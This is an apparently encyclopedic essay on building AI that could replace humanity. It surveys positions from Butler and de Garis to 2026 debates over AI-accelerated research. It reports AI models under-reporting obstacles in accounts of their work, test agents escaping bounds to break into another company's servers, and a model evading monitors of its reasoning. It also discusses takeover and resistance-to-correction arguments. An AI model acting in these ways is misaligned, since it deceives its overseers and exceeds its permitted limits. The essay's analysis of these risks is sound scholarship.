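# Whether to build machines that could replace people: the positions, the paths between them, and how to act under uncertainty

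## What it would mean for machines to replace people

Machines that could replace people would be artificial intelligence (AI) systems capable enough to run an economy or a state without human help, and perhaps to carry on after humans have gone. Some people want to build them, others want every country to forbid them, and many look for a middle course, such as building slowly or building only machines of limited power. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler raised the question of whether to build such machines, and for most of the time since, it interested mainly novelists, philosophers and a few engineers. By September 2026 the heads of several large AI companies were arguing in public over whether to slow down, and the president of the United States had joined the argument.

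### Three senses of replacement

A machine replaces a person at work when it does a job that the person used to do. Looms replaced weavers in this way. Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, is a present-day case. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive AI agents (programs that carry out tasks of many steps) worked six hours there for every hour employees worked. Junior posts also made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring than before. Staff still direct the agents but have trouble keeping up with them. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. This is a company's study of itself, and few employers have reorganised their work around AI to the same extent.

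Replacement in control happens when people survive but machines determine the direction of society. People might choose this, in which case it is a handover, or they might drift into it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how the drift could work. Economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because both need human labour to run. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of national output, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% of it for over a century. A person can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for wages, and because the buyer earns wages too. If AI does the work, people by default lose those wages, and with them their influence over what the economy produces.

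Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive each step. A firm that keeps humans in charge of its decisions loses ground to one that does not. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens than one funded by taxes on their earnings. Companies that grow rich on AI can spend the money on shaping law and public opinion, which makes the process harder to stop. People might stay comfortable throughout, with an income from shares or the state, while their part in decisions shrinks towards nothing. In a worse version, machines outbid people for land and energy, and people can no longer afford to live.

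Replacement as a species happens when humans die out and machines continue. It could follow from a loss of control, since people who command no resources may not be able to feed themselves. It could also happen quickly if a very capable AI acted against human survival. If terrorists used AI to design a germ that killed everyone, and no machine could keep itself running afterwards, humans would be extinct but not replaced.

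The dispute over whether to build such machines is about control and survival. Job losses matter to it mainly because they could lead to the loss of either, though they may not. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved into more complex ones. Kulveit and colleagues have to assume that AI will leave people no work to move into. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios like theirs, observes that they all assume uninterrupted technical progress. If progress stalled while some essential work still required people, people would keep the leverage that work gives them.

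### Superintelligence, alignment and existential risk

A superintelligence is an AI that surpasses humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. It would do better than the best lawyers at law, the best chemists at chemistry and the best generals at strategy. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it cannot do other work such as drafting a lease. Nobody is known to have built a superintelligence. The most discussed route is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs and builds its own successor, which then does the same. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that the company has not reached recursive self-improvement and describes it as possible but not inevitable.

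Alignment means making an AI's goals and conduct match what its makers or humanity intend. The usual example of failure is King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for, that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then found that he could not eat. A small present-day example comes from safety tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models. When reporting on their work, they left out obstacles they had met more often than an earlier model did, so a user who wanted a full account got a partial one. The intentions of an AI's makers can also conflict with those of humanity, because an AI could match its makers' wishes perfectly while they used it to rule everyone else.

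Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A germ that killed everyone would cause extinction. A world government that kept its subjects in misery and could never be removed would cause a permanent loss of prospects. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, prefer to use the term primarily for extinction because that is what most people in the AI debate have in mind, though they acknowledge that philosophers use it more widely. Only the wider meaning covers replacement in control, since machines could look after people and decide everything for them without any extra deaths.

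### AI systems in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026 AI systems were writing software, finding security flaws and doing much of the research that goes into new AI systems, under human direction. On 17 November OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report on its newest models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), the larger model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity and was its first public release to reach the High threshold for helping to improve AI. Given recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of an attacker's choice in 53.5% of attempts, against 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, but no model broke into a fully protected target. At Anthropic, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led"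 26% of AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading meant completing most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervised, and none of the work Anthropic measured ran without people. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining the company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) gives the share as about 80%. Outsiders cannot check this well because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic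 in October 2026* (2026).

### The questions on which people divide

People disagree about whether machines able to replace humanity are possible soon. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study, thinks they may be. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She calls the extrapolation naive. It holds only if better AI keeps producing faster research and nothing else, such as the supply of computing power for experiments, gets in the way. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind on the point several times and was not confident. On the other side, the computer scientist Andrew Ng compared fear of AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars before anyone has landed there, but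 that was in 2015, before ChatGPT existed, and the comparison is less convincing now. Doubts that faster research will lead to a mind better than ours at nearly everything are easier to defend, because METR measured benchmark scores at one company and those scores do not settle the matter.

A separate disagreement is about control. Swoboda and colleagues lay out the usual case for pessimism:

- People find it hard to specify what they really want, as Midas did.
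- Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and gathers resources, so a capable AI is likely to pursue both, whatever its makers asked for.
- When the makers notice a mistake and try to correct it, the system may therefore resist.
- If the AI is by then a superintelligence, it could foresee and defeat their attempts.

The psychologist Steven Pinker has objected that the urge to dominate comes from natural selection, which no AI has gone through. The computer scientist Yann LeCun sees no reason to build a drive for self-preservation into a machine. Neither objection fully answers the argument, which doesn't depend on such drives. A delivery robot can't make deliveries while it is switched off, and a system good enough at planning deliveries could take that into account. The evidence on whether real systems would plan this way is mixed so far. In the summer of 2026,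 AI agents being tested at OpenAI got onto the internet and spent days breaking into another company's servers. They went far outside their bounds, though this is not the same as resisting correction. Anthropic runs every action of its internal agents past an automatic monitor, which in August blocked about one decision in 47,000. A monitor is useful only while the systems do not learn to get around it. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading checks on its written reasoning in some tests.

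Controlling each machine may also not be enough. Every company's AI could do exactly what that company wants while competition between the companies still pushes people out of every decision that matters. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues consider aligning individual systems insufficient.

Even if people could control such machines, or at least choose what kind would succeed them, they would still disagree about whether a future run by machines could be good. Successionists hold that it would be good, or acceptable, for AI to succeed humanity even if humans die out. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, hold that even if nobody's quality of life fell, humanity would have lost something enormous, the ability to direct resources to ends of its own choosing. In *AI #197*, thezvi also opposes giving the future to AI, but expects strong pressure to do so once a superintelligence exists, and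 concludes that people without a good plan for that moment should not build one. Much of this disagreement depends on questions of value that no experiment can settle, such as whether self-government is worth having when someone else would govern better.

The remaining question is who may decide. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary reports that powerful people disagreed widely in September 2026. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for government regulation and an industry-wide slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia argued that companies would set a safe pace on their own. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted companies to rely on independent evaluators. President Donald Trump called the fears "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, accused the companies of "gambling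 with our lives", a complaint about both consent and danger.

Different answers to these questions lead to different positions. The table lists the answers that usually go with each position, though individuals often depart from them.

| Position | Possible soon? | Could people control them? | Could a future run by them be good? | Who may decide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Yes, or in time | Perhaps not, and it matters less | Yes, perhaps better than ours | Those able to build |
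| Forbid | Perhaps, and that is enough | No, or nobody can be sure | No | Humanity, through law and treaty |
| Merge | Yes, or in time | By becoming part of them | Yes, if people join in | Each person |
| Build under limits | Perhaps | Perhaps, given time and testing | Only if people keep a say | Governments, or companies under outside checks |
| Doubt that the question is pressing | No, or nobody knows | Yes, as with other machines | Too early to ask | Existing regulators, on present harms |

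The researcher Hugo de Garis called people who want to build such machines Cosmists, people who want to forbid them Terrans, and people who want to merge with them Cyborgs. Cosmists and Terrans often agree about how powerful the machines would be but disagree about whether humans ought to come first. People who want to forbid the machines and people who would build them under limits may both call for a halt today, so their positions can look alike for years. The difference shows only when someone asks them what would have to happen for work to start again.

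Doubters are the most mixed group. Some think superintelligence is far off or impossible. Others argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already does, such as misinformation, loss of privacy and biased decisions. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Distraction Argument. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru has criticised people who invest heavily in AI companies and then warn of doom. Swoboda and colleagues tested the claim that such warnings feed hype and investment, which is one part of the argument. Funding for generative AI did rise nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that the warnings caused it and thought the success of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation. Even if the warnings did raise investment, the extra money could pay for work on both kinds of harm. A sound version of the argument would show only that people should attend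 to something else first, not whether the machines are dangerous.

### Why the choice is unusual

Governments usually regulate a technology by trial and error. For example, they license a drug and withdraw it if they learn that it harms patients. They could not reverse a decision that had led to extinction, and Kulveit and colleagues think a loss of control could be "effectively irreversible" too. Past tyrannies needed human soldiers, farmers and clerks, and tended to collapse when they could no longer support these people. A state that ran on machines would not have that weakness. Some sceptics reply that people will have many chances to step in before matters go so far, which Swoboda and colleagues call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. This is a fair reply to stories of sudden takeover, but it is weaker against gradual change, in which each step looks profitable and no single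 step looks like the moment to stop. Refusing to build is easier to undo, since people can build later, but they would go without the benefits in the meantime. Anthropic, for one, expects enormous good for science and health care, and building later would not help patients who had already died waiting for a cure.

The choice to build such machines also affects people who have no part in making it. If one company or state built a superintelligence that escaped control, farmers in Peru and schoolchildren in Japan would face the consequences along with the builder's own shareholders. One company's restraint would not protect everyone in the same way, because its rivals would remain free to continue. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), for example, reports that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier while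 its chief executive called for the industry to slow down. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts to METR's report partly by arguing that the missing details could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Withholding such details may slow rivals, but it also gives the people who bear the risk less information with which to judge it.

No species on record has built its own successor, so the probability of replacement can't be estimated from past cases, as an insurer estimates the risk of fire from the number of houses that burn each year. People rely on comparisons instead. Those who compare AI to the power loom will expect workers to find new jobs, as weavers' descendants did, while those who compare it to the arrival of a more capable species will expect much worse. Measurements like METR's can narrow the disagreement over how fast AI is improving, but they can't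 settle which comparison is right. Any probability of replacement is therefore a judgement, which is why people in the dispute have turned to general rules for acting before a risk is known, such as precaution and expected value.

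## 1863 to 2008: from Samuel Butler to the Cosmists and Terrans

### Butler's case for destroying machines early

The oldest comparison in this dispute is with evolution. In June 1863 the Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". It was by Samuel Butler, a young sheep farmer who had been reading Charles Darwin. Butler treated machinery as a new kingdom of life that had developed from the lever, much as animals had developed from simpler forms. In his account, human choice took the place of natural selection. People kept and copied the machines that served them best, so machines improved far faster than animals did. Butler wrote that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". Engineers were also giving machines the means to regulate themselves, which he thought would do for them what intellect had done for people.

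Butler expected the machines that succeeded people to be kind. People would stand to them as dogs and horses stand to people, and would probably live better than before, because the machines would need people to build, fuel and repair them. He still called for people to destroy every machine immediately, and said that any objection that this was impossible proved that human servitude had already begun. This is hard to take as an argument, since Butler counts every answer in his favour. His remark about kindness matters more, because it is conditional. The machines treat people well for as long as they need people in order to reproduce. Kulveit and colleagues, writing in 2025, put the same dependence at the centre of their account of how people could lose control.

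In his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler gave a longer version of his argument to a philosopher in an imaginary country. The narrator, a traveller, translates the philosopher's treatise, "The Book of the Machines", which had led the Erewhonians to wreck their complicated machines some five hundred years earlier. The philosopher argues that anyone who had seen the earth when it was a hot ball of rock would have said that conscious beings could never come out of it, so the lack of consciousness in existing machines is poor evidence about later ones. He adds that conscious beings have existed for perhaps twenty million years, while machines have made most of their progress in the last thousand. He fears how quickly machines are turning into something else, not any machine that already exists.

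The writer wants to destroy the advanced machines while they are still harmless, because delay makes them stronger and harder to give up. The writer thinks that people would be extinct in six weeks if they lost every tool and the knowledge of how to make more, so it is already too late to abolish machinery altogether. Partial abolition also becomes more painful with delay. Steam power has allowed the population to grow, and suddenly withdrawing it would be like doubling the number of people without providing any more food. Competition makes restraint harder too, since anyone who neglects machinery falls behind a rival who does not.

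He also answers several objections:

- Machines cannot reproduce by themselves. Neither can red clover, he replies, which needs bees to carry its pollen, and people may be the machines' bees.
- People can scrap any machine that stops serving them. They can, but they replace it with a better one, and this is how machines improve.
- The change would be gradual, the new masters would be kind, and the whole thing may be ten thousand years away, so there is no need to worry. To this he replies only that he has nothing in common with people who think so.

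The last reply expresses horror. The writer says he would lose all self-respect if he believed that any of his ancestors had not been human, and he feels the same about his descendants. Butler had read Darwin with admiration and knew that the ancestors had not been human. A reader who has come to accept nonhuman ancestors may wonder why nonhuman descendants should be different. One answer, which the writer doesn't give, is that nobody's remote ancestors can lose anything now, whereas people alive during a replacement could lose their lives or their say in what happens.

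The weakest step in the treatise is the inference that machines will rule people because people depend on them. People depend on wheat at least as much as on engines, but wheat does not govern them. The argument that machines become harder to give up over time still holds, because a society could be unable to give up a technology that had no will.

In a preface of June 1872, Butler described these chapters as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy", aimed at another book that he declined to name. Some reviewers had taken them for mockery of Darwin, which he denied. So he should not be counted as an early campaigner against machines. His argument may still be better than he intended, but he warned that a clever analogy can be made to prove almost anything.

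### Machines as limbs

Only one Erewhonian seriously tries to answer the treatise. He says a machine is just an extra limb that people keep outside the body. A spade lengthens the forearm, a pocket-book holds part of the memory, and a train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. Butler had already taken this view in a newspaper essay of July 1865, reprinted in the posthumous collection *Canterbury Pieces* (Butler, 1914). There he called it a mistake to treat machines as creatures and expect them to triumph over mankind. He seems to have thought the limb idea the more promising of his two ideas. In 1901 he wrote that it had led him to a theory of life that he believed to be "quite sound".

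If machines are limbs, people who improve their machines are improving themselves, and there is no successor to fear. This argument works for the spade, which does nothing until somebody picks it up. It works less well for a steam engine that adjusts its own speed, and badly for a machine that could choose its own tasks. A surgeon's robotic arm is a limb while the surgeon guides it, but if it decided whom to operate on, the surgeon would be closer to an assistant.

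Even the defender of machines feared that people would grow weak as machines did more for them, until a man was only a soul with a mechanism attached. He also noticed that the rich could afford more limbs than the poor, with only millionaires owning the full set, and he classified people by their horse-power. Butler was joking about Victorian snobbery, but his point about wealth applies to every later proposal to merge people with machines, because the parts cost money.

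### The 271-year limit

The treatise called on Erewhon to destroy every mechanical improvement of the previous three hundred years, although its writer would have preferred five hundred. The Erewhonians settled on 271 after several years of argument over a kind of mangle, a machine for pressing laundry, that washerwomen used a great deal. They finally ruled that the mangle was dangerous, and 271 years was just long enough to ban it.

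A limit by date is easy to apply, because an inspector needs to know only when a device was invented and does not have to guess what it might become. But age has little to do with danger. The rule forbids a harmless mangle and would permit any weapon invented 272 years before. Any simple limit will forbid some harmless things and allow some harmful ones, and the Erewhonians' years of quarrelling suggest that people will fight hardest over cases near the limit.

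The limit also led to a civil war between machinists and anti-machinists, which is said to have killed half the population. The anti-machinists invented new weapons to win it, and they failed to destroy the knowledge of the machines. About three hundred years later, when nobody cared any more, scholars collected the surviving fragments and worked out what each machine had been for. They treated the fragments as curiosities, as English antiquarians treated flint arrowheads. By then people could probably have rebuilt the machines, but the prohibition held because nobody wanted them.

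### From Bernal to Moravec

In 1929 the crystallographer J. D. Bernal published *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, a short book about the far future. He imagined that some people would replace most of their bodies with machinery and move into space, while others kept their old bodies and stayed on earth. The altered people might look after the rest as if in a well-run zoo. Bernal thus added to the argument the idea that merging with machines might split humanity in two.

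I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave an early argument for recursive self-improvement. In a 1965 article, he reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good did not explain how to meet this condition.

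Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was disturbed when people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he distinguished what computers can do from what people ought to let them do. He thought a computer should not be a judge, even if it could reach the same verdicts as a human judge, because judging calls for wisdom and for having lived as a human being. This objection applies even to a perfectly obedient machine.

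The roboticist Hans Moravec took a friendlier view in *Mind Children* (1988). He argued that people pass on knowledge and culture as well as genes, and that machines could inherit the culture and carry it much further. To him, that inheritance would make them humanity's children, and parents expect their children to outlive them. The comparison leaves out the possibility that the machines might kill the people they replace, which children rarely do to their parents.

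### De Garis from 1989 to 2008

Hugo de Garis, an Australian born in 1947, studied mathematics and physics and then spent his career trying to build artificial brains, in Japan, the United States and China. *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990), written in May 1989, introduces its subject with a comparison to the nuclear physicists of the 1930s, few of whom had thought hard about where their discovery could lead. He observed that an "artilect", his short form of "artificial intellect", would lack a bomb's advantage of being stupid.

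He worried about an artilect that redesigned itself by trial and error, making random changes to parts of itself and keeping the ones that worked. It would need some standard for what worked, and he suspected that the only one available might be survival, as it is for living things. Its makers could build in sympathy for people, but a later change might remove it, and people would not be clever enough to foresee this. If materials ran short, the artilects might decide to get rid of people, as the inferior species that consumed the most.

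De Garis accepted that people would also build intelligent machines that stayed obedient, but he didn't count them as artilects. His definition therefore excluded from the debate any machine that met Good's condition, even though such a machine would be the obvious thing for the two sides to agree on.

In 1989 he still saw ways out. He hoped that within a generation there would be a skeleton world government able to ban, or at least suspend, work on artilects beyond an agreed point. He also suggested sending people who wanted artilects to a distant planet, where they could build them and take the consequences, but he doubted this plan because the artilects might come back.

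By 2001, de Garis no longer saw a way to avoid "gigadeath", his word for a war that kills billions. *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001), a draft of the book he published four years later, describes him lying awake, trying and failing to think of a realistic future without it. Friends had accused him of hypocrisy for asking humanity to choose a side without choosing one himself, so he declared himself a Cosmist at heart who raised the Terran alarm in public. He kept building artificial brains. He thought that near-human intelligence was decades away, that household robots would be useful in the meantime, and that people should have the debate before they needed the answer.

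De Garis states his position most compactly in a 2008 conference paper, *The Artilect War*, which shares its title with his book. He predicts that world politics this century will centre on which species should be dominant, as it centred last century on who should own capital, and that the dispute will end in war. At the time, he was running a four-year, 3-million-yuan project in China to build an artificial brain from 15,000 modules.

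### The Cosmist arguments

Cosmists begin their argument with the scale of the universe, which is billions of years old and contains a trillion trillion stars. People live about eighty years, and de Garis says that their preoccupations seem pathetic by comparison. Artilects could travel through the cosmos and understand it. In the 2001 draft, de Garis makes the same case with a story. A visitor with godlike powers reaches the earth three billion years ago, finds only bacteria, and alters them so that they can never evolve into anything larger, which means there will be no plants, no animals and no Beethoven. Most people would call this a tragedy, even though the larger creatures that evolved in reality have eaten vast numbers of bacteria. De Garis says that people who refuse to build artilects are doing what the visitor did.

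It is a good story, and it shows that a world can be worse for lacking something that nobody in it misses. But the people judging it are themselves the winners. Also, eating bacteria wrongs nobody, but killing people would wrong them, because they have plans and an opinion on the matter.

The next argument is close to religion. Most Cosmists, as de Garis describes them, have given up traditional faith but still feel a need for awe, which building gods would satisfy. This explains why someone might devote their life to the project, but it gives people who do not feel the same awe no reason to support it, though they would bear the same risk.

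His other arguments are forecasts of what people will do. Human beings are curious and ambitious by nature, so they will build artilects because they can. Once robots and artificial brains are the world's largest industry, its growth will be hard to stop. Armed forces will be even harder to stop, because neither the United States nor China could let the other get ahead in intelligent soldier robots. The military forecast is quite plausible, but a person could believe all of these forecasts and still think that building artilects would be a crime. The forecasts are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, because if nothing can stop artilects, the Terrans cannot win and have no reason to fight.

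### The Terran arguments

The main Terran argument is that artilects might come to regard people as pests and could easily wipe them out. De Garis points out that people do not hate mosquitoes, but swat them without a thought for how marvellously a mosquito is made. Terrans say that nobody could be certain artilects would not treat people the same way, and that the only way to eliminate the risk is never to build them. The argument therefore does not require Terrans to show that it would happen.

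The argument about unpredictability is more specific. De Garis expected engineers to evolve artilects, because a brain with a quadrillion connections is too complicated to design by hand. An engineer who evolves a circuit tries many variants and keeps those that score best on a test, often without knowing why they work. Good scores give only limited assurance about how the circuit will behave outside the test. Developers in 2026 train their systems on huge amounts of data instead, but they too get a working network that nobody wrote line by line, so his argument has held up better than his prediction about the method.

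Terrans also object that Cosmists would gamble with other people's lives. Unlike a mountaineer, who mainly risks his own life, a Cosmist who builds an artilect endangers billions of people who never agreed to it. This may be the strongest Terran argument, since it holds even if the danger is fairly small. But it also counts against the Terrans in the paper, who would kill millions of Cosmists to save billions of other people, because those caught in the war would not have agreed to that either.

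Terrans would have to strike before artilects and Cyborgs exist, because ordinary people could not defeat them afterwards. This is the reasoning of "The Book of the Machines", except that the target is now other people. De Garis imagines assassinations of company heads and arson at robot factories, followed by a coup in which Terrans seize the world government and start a purge. In 1989 he had seen a world government as the best hope of preventing the conflict. Cosmists would have foreseen the attack from the Terrans' own arguments and armed themselves in advance.

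### The Cyborg way out

Cyborgs want to become artilects by gradually adding components to their own brains. Some claim that this would end the conflict, because if everybody became an artilect, there would be no humans left to exterminate and godlike beings would still exist.

De Garis calls this naive because it would work only if all of humanity changed at the same rate. His objection is strong because some people would refuse, others could not afford to change, and the first to change would soon be far ahead of both, as in Bernal's split and the Erewhonian joke about millionaires.

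Terrans object that a Cyborg is no longer human. De Garis estimated that a grain of sugar could in principle hold trillions of times the computing capacity of a brain. If a mother put such a grain into her baby's head, the child would spend only about a trillionth of its mind on human thoughts. In his view, she would in effect have killed the baby and replaced it with an artilect. Terrans would hate Cyborgs as much as they hated artilects, and would grow more paranoid because they could not easily tell a Cyborg from a human at a distance.

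The example is frightening because it is an extreme case. A cochlear implant, which restores some hearing to deaf people, also puts electronics in the head, and nobody thinks the patient has died. A Terran would have to draw a line somewhere between the implant and the grain of sugar, and limited forms of merging might be acceptable, as some present-day advocates of merging hope. De Garis has the Terrans treat all advanced Cyborgs as enemies. He may be right about how frightened people would behave, but that would not show that every merger amounts to replacement.

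### From atoms to gods

De Garis based his claim that artilects would be godlike on a calculation. He took the brain to have 100 billion neurons, each with 10,000 connections that signal up to ten times a second, which makes 10¹⁶ bits per second. He then extended Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two, until a single atom stored one bit, which he expected by about 2020. An object that fits in the hand contains about 10²⁴ atoms, and he supposed that each could switch in a quadrillionth of a second. That gives 10³⁹ bits per second, which he rounded up to 10⁴⁰.

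| | Bits per second | Multiple of the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 10¹⁶ | 1 |
| Handheld artilect | 10⁴⁰ | 10²⁴ |
| Artilect the size of an asteroid | 10⁵² | 10³⁶ |

The date was wrong. In 2017 researchers at IBM did store one bit on a single atom of holmium, but they needed a laboratory microscope and a temperature close to absolute zero. The best phones of 2020 held about a terabyte, roughly a hundred-billionth of the forecast for a handheld object. Moore's law never supported the forecast. A good phone in 2008 stored about 16 gigabytes, and reaching 10²⁴ bits from there takes 43 doublings. At one doubling every one to two years, that would happen between 2051 and 2094.

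This error weakens the argument less than it seems to, because the war was predicted for late in the century anyway, and a machine could be dangerous with far less than 10²⁴ times the capacity of a brain.

The step from speed to intelligence is a bigger problem, because a faster computer running a bad program still gives bad answers. De Garis knew this, and noted that the top supercomputers of 2008 were already close to the brain's processing rate but far from intelligent. He expected neuroscience to supply what was missing, once molecule-sized robots had shown how the brain works. Those robots were never built, and engineers instead made much of their progress by training large artificial neural networks without first understanding the brain. The path he thought necessary turned out not to be, so he may have been too cautious on this point.

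Even with a good program, intelligence doesn't increase in proportion to speed. A chess program that runs twice as fast typically gains a modest number of rating points. A machine with 10²⁴ times the processing rate of a brain might be far cleverer than any person, but nobody can calculate how much cleverer from that ratio.

The Cosmists' case depends on the ratio more than the Terrans' does. In the 2001 draft, de Garis has them say that one artilect is "worth" a trillion trillion (10²⁴) human beings, the same number as in the hardware calculation. He treats a processing rate as a measure of moral worth without giving an argument for it. If processing rate did measure moral worth, each of the supercomputers of 2008 would have mattered about as much as a person, and switching one off would have been a serious moral matter.

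### The forecast of billions dead

To estimate the number of deaths, de Garis graphed the death tolls of major wars. He put the Napoleonic Wars at 1 million, the First World War at 20 million and the Second at 50 to 100 million, then extended the curve, which reached billions by the late twenty-first century.

Three points are too few to support that conclusion. If war deaths kept growing at a constant rate, set by the rise from the Napoleonic Wars to the Second World War, a war in 2080 would kill about 3 billion people on his lower figure for the Second World War. On his higher figure it would kill about 12 billion, more than the number of people now alive. His figure for the Napoleonic Wars is also doubtful, since many historians put the deaths at several million. The graph omits the Taiping Rebellion in China, which killed at least 20 million people in the 1850s and 1860s and does not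 fit a smooth rise. No war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War.

A large nuclear war might still kill billions of people, but that risk comes from the weapons, not the curve. The curve also doesn't show whether such a war will happen. De Garis calls gigadeath the typical toll of any major war late in the century, whatever its cause. He bases his claim that this particular war is coming on how bitter the disagreement will be, and his main evidence for that bitterness is a series of votes.

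### The votes

De Garis usually ended his talks by asking the audience whether humanity should build artilects "despite the risk that they might decide" to wipe humanity out. The answers generally ranged from 60–40 in favour to 60–40 against. This surprised him because, according to the 2001 draft, he had expected about 10% to be Cosmists. He concluded that the world would split evenly and that this would make the war worse.

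The votes cannot support that conclusion. People who attend a lecture on godlike machines are more interested in them than most, and these people had just spent about an hour listening to a man who builds artificial brains and finds the prospect magnificent. He also doesn't report when or where the votes took place, or how many people voted. Surveys of the public, which became common after 2023, are a better guide to what people in general want.

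The question was also vague, because "might" could mean one chance in a million or one in two, and a person could sensibly vote yes in one case and no in the other. Voters could not choose to wait fifty years or to build only machines that stay obedient.

De Garis also noticed that most people, like himself, were both awed by what artilects could become and horrified at the thought of the war. He took this ambivalence as a sign of trouble ahead, but it could just as easily make war less likely. Wars need people who are sure of their side, and someone who half agrees with the enemy is likely to accept a compromise.

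### Whether a compromise could hold

De Garis calls the decision binary because people can either build artilects or not. That is true at any one moment, but over a century people can also decide when to build, how capable the machines should be, who controls them and what tests they must pass first. His writings contain several intermediate positions, including the ban beyond an agreed point, the distant planet, the obedient machines and a limit on the intelligence of robots. His 2001 plan, to continue the research for some decades and then let humanity decide, was another.

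The beliefs de Garis gives the Cosmists are compatible with waiting. They care about a universe that has lasted for billions of years, and a delay of two hundred years is negligible on that scale. A Cosmist who wanted artilects to flourish might even prefer to wait, since an artilect built in a hurry during an arms race could turn out badly by Cosmist standards too. Only people who want to meet an artilect themselves have a reason to hurry, and de Garis was not among them, since he expected to die before anyone built one.

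Terrans look less flexible because de Garis has them insist on zero risk, but a war that might kill billions is also a risk to the species they want to save. Suppose the war would kill four of the eight billion people alive, and victory would remove the danger from artilects completely. If only those eight billion count, the war saves lives on average only when the chance that artilects would kill everybody is above one half. Terrans who also count future generations would go to war at a lower probability, though they would have to allow for the chance that the war ended those generations too. De Garis never gives a probability, so he cannot show that a reasonable Terran would choose war over a treaty that left some risk.

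His own comparison with the Cold War also counts against his conclusion. Capitalist and communist states disagreed about who should own capital, armed themselves to destroy each other, and fought terrible wars through their allies. But they never fought the general war that both prepared for, and they signed treaties limiting their weapons without giving up their beliefs.

The problem of enforcement is a better reason for pessimism. If a small group could build an artilect in secret, a single violation could undo any agreement, and the Terrans would get no second chance. An agreement would then need inspectors with the power to enter laboratories in every country, including military ones. De Garis saw this in 1989, when he wanted a world government to enforce such limits and feared that the armed forces would keep funding artilects until it was too late. He may have been right about the armed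 forces, but that is a judgement about governments and how easily they can be watched, and it does not follow from what Cosmists or Terrans believe.

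## 2000 to 2014: giving up dangerous research, and the first intermediate proposals

De Garis expected large industries and armed forces to build the machines he feared. In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned that individuals might soon be able to cause a catastrophe by themselves. His essay in *Wired* magazine, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", dealt with robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things at the scale of atoms). Joy wanted people to give up the most dangerous research in all three fields, a policy he called relinquishment. He had already raised the subject in a short talk in October 1999, *Technology and Humanity Reach Crossroads*, where he argued that science could show people what was possible but not what they should become.

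### Self-replication

Joy's argument started from his expectation that the personal computers of 2030 would be a million times as powerful as those of 2000, according to Dixon (2000) in *Manifest Technology*. That takes twenty doublings, or one every eighteen months. Biologists were doing more of their work on computers, so Joy thought a person could eventually use such a machine to design a new disease.

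In Walker's *An Interview with Bill Joy*, Joy contrasted a bomb, which a factory makes and somebody sets off, with influenza, which spreads without further help by using the people it infects to make more of itself. One small act could therefore do enormous harm that nobody could undo. Joy feared an engineered plague, microscopic machines that consumed the living world as they multiplied ("grey goo"), and intelligent robots that built more robots.

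Of these, only the robots would replace people. Moravec, who debated Joy at Stanford that spring, argued that machines that wiped out humanity would still be a higher form of evolution. Joy replied that people had long ago stopped leaving their future to natural selection. For example, most Western societies support people who cannot support themselves, even though businesses would be more efficient if they did not have to pay for it.

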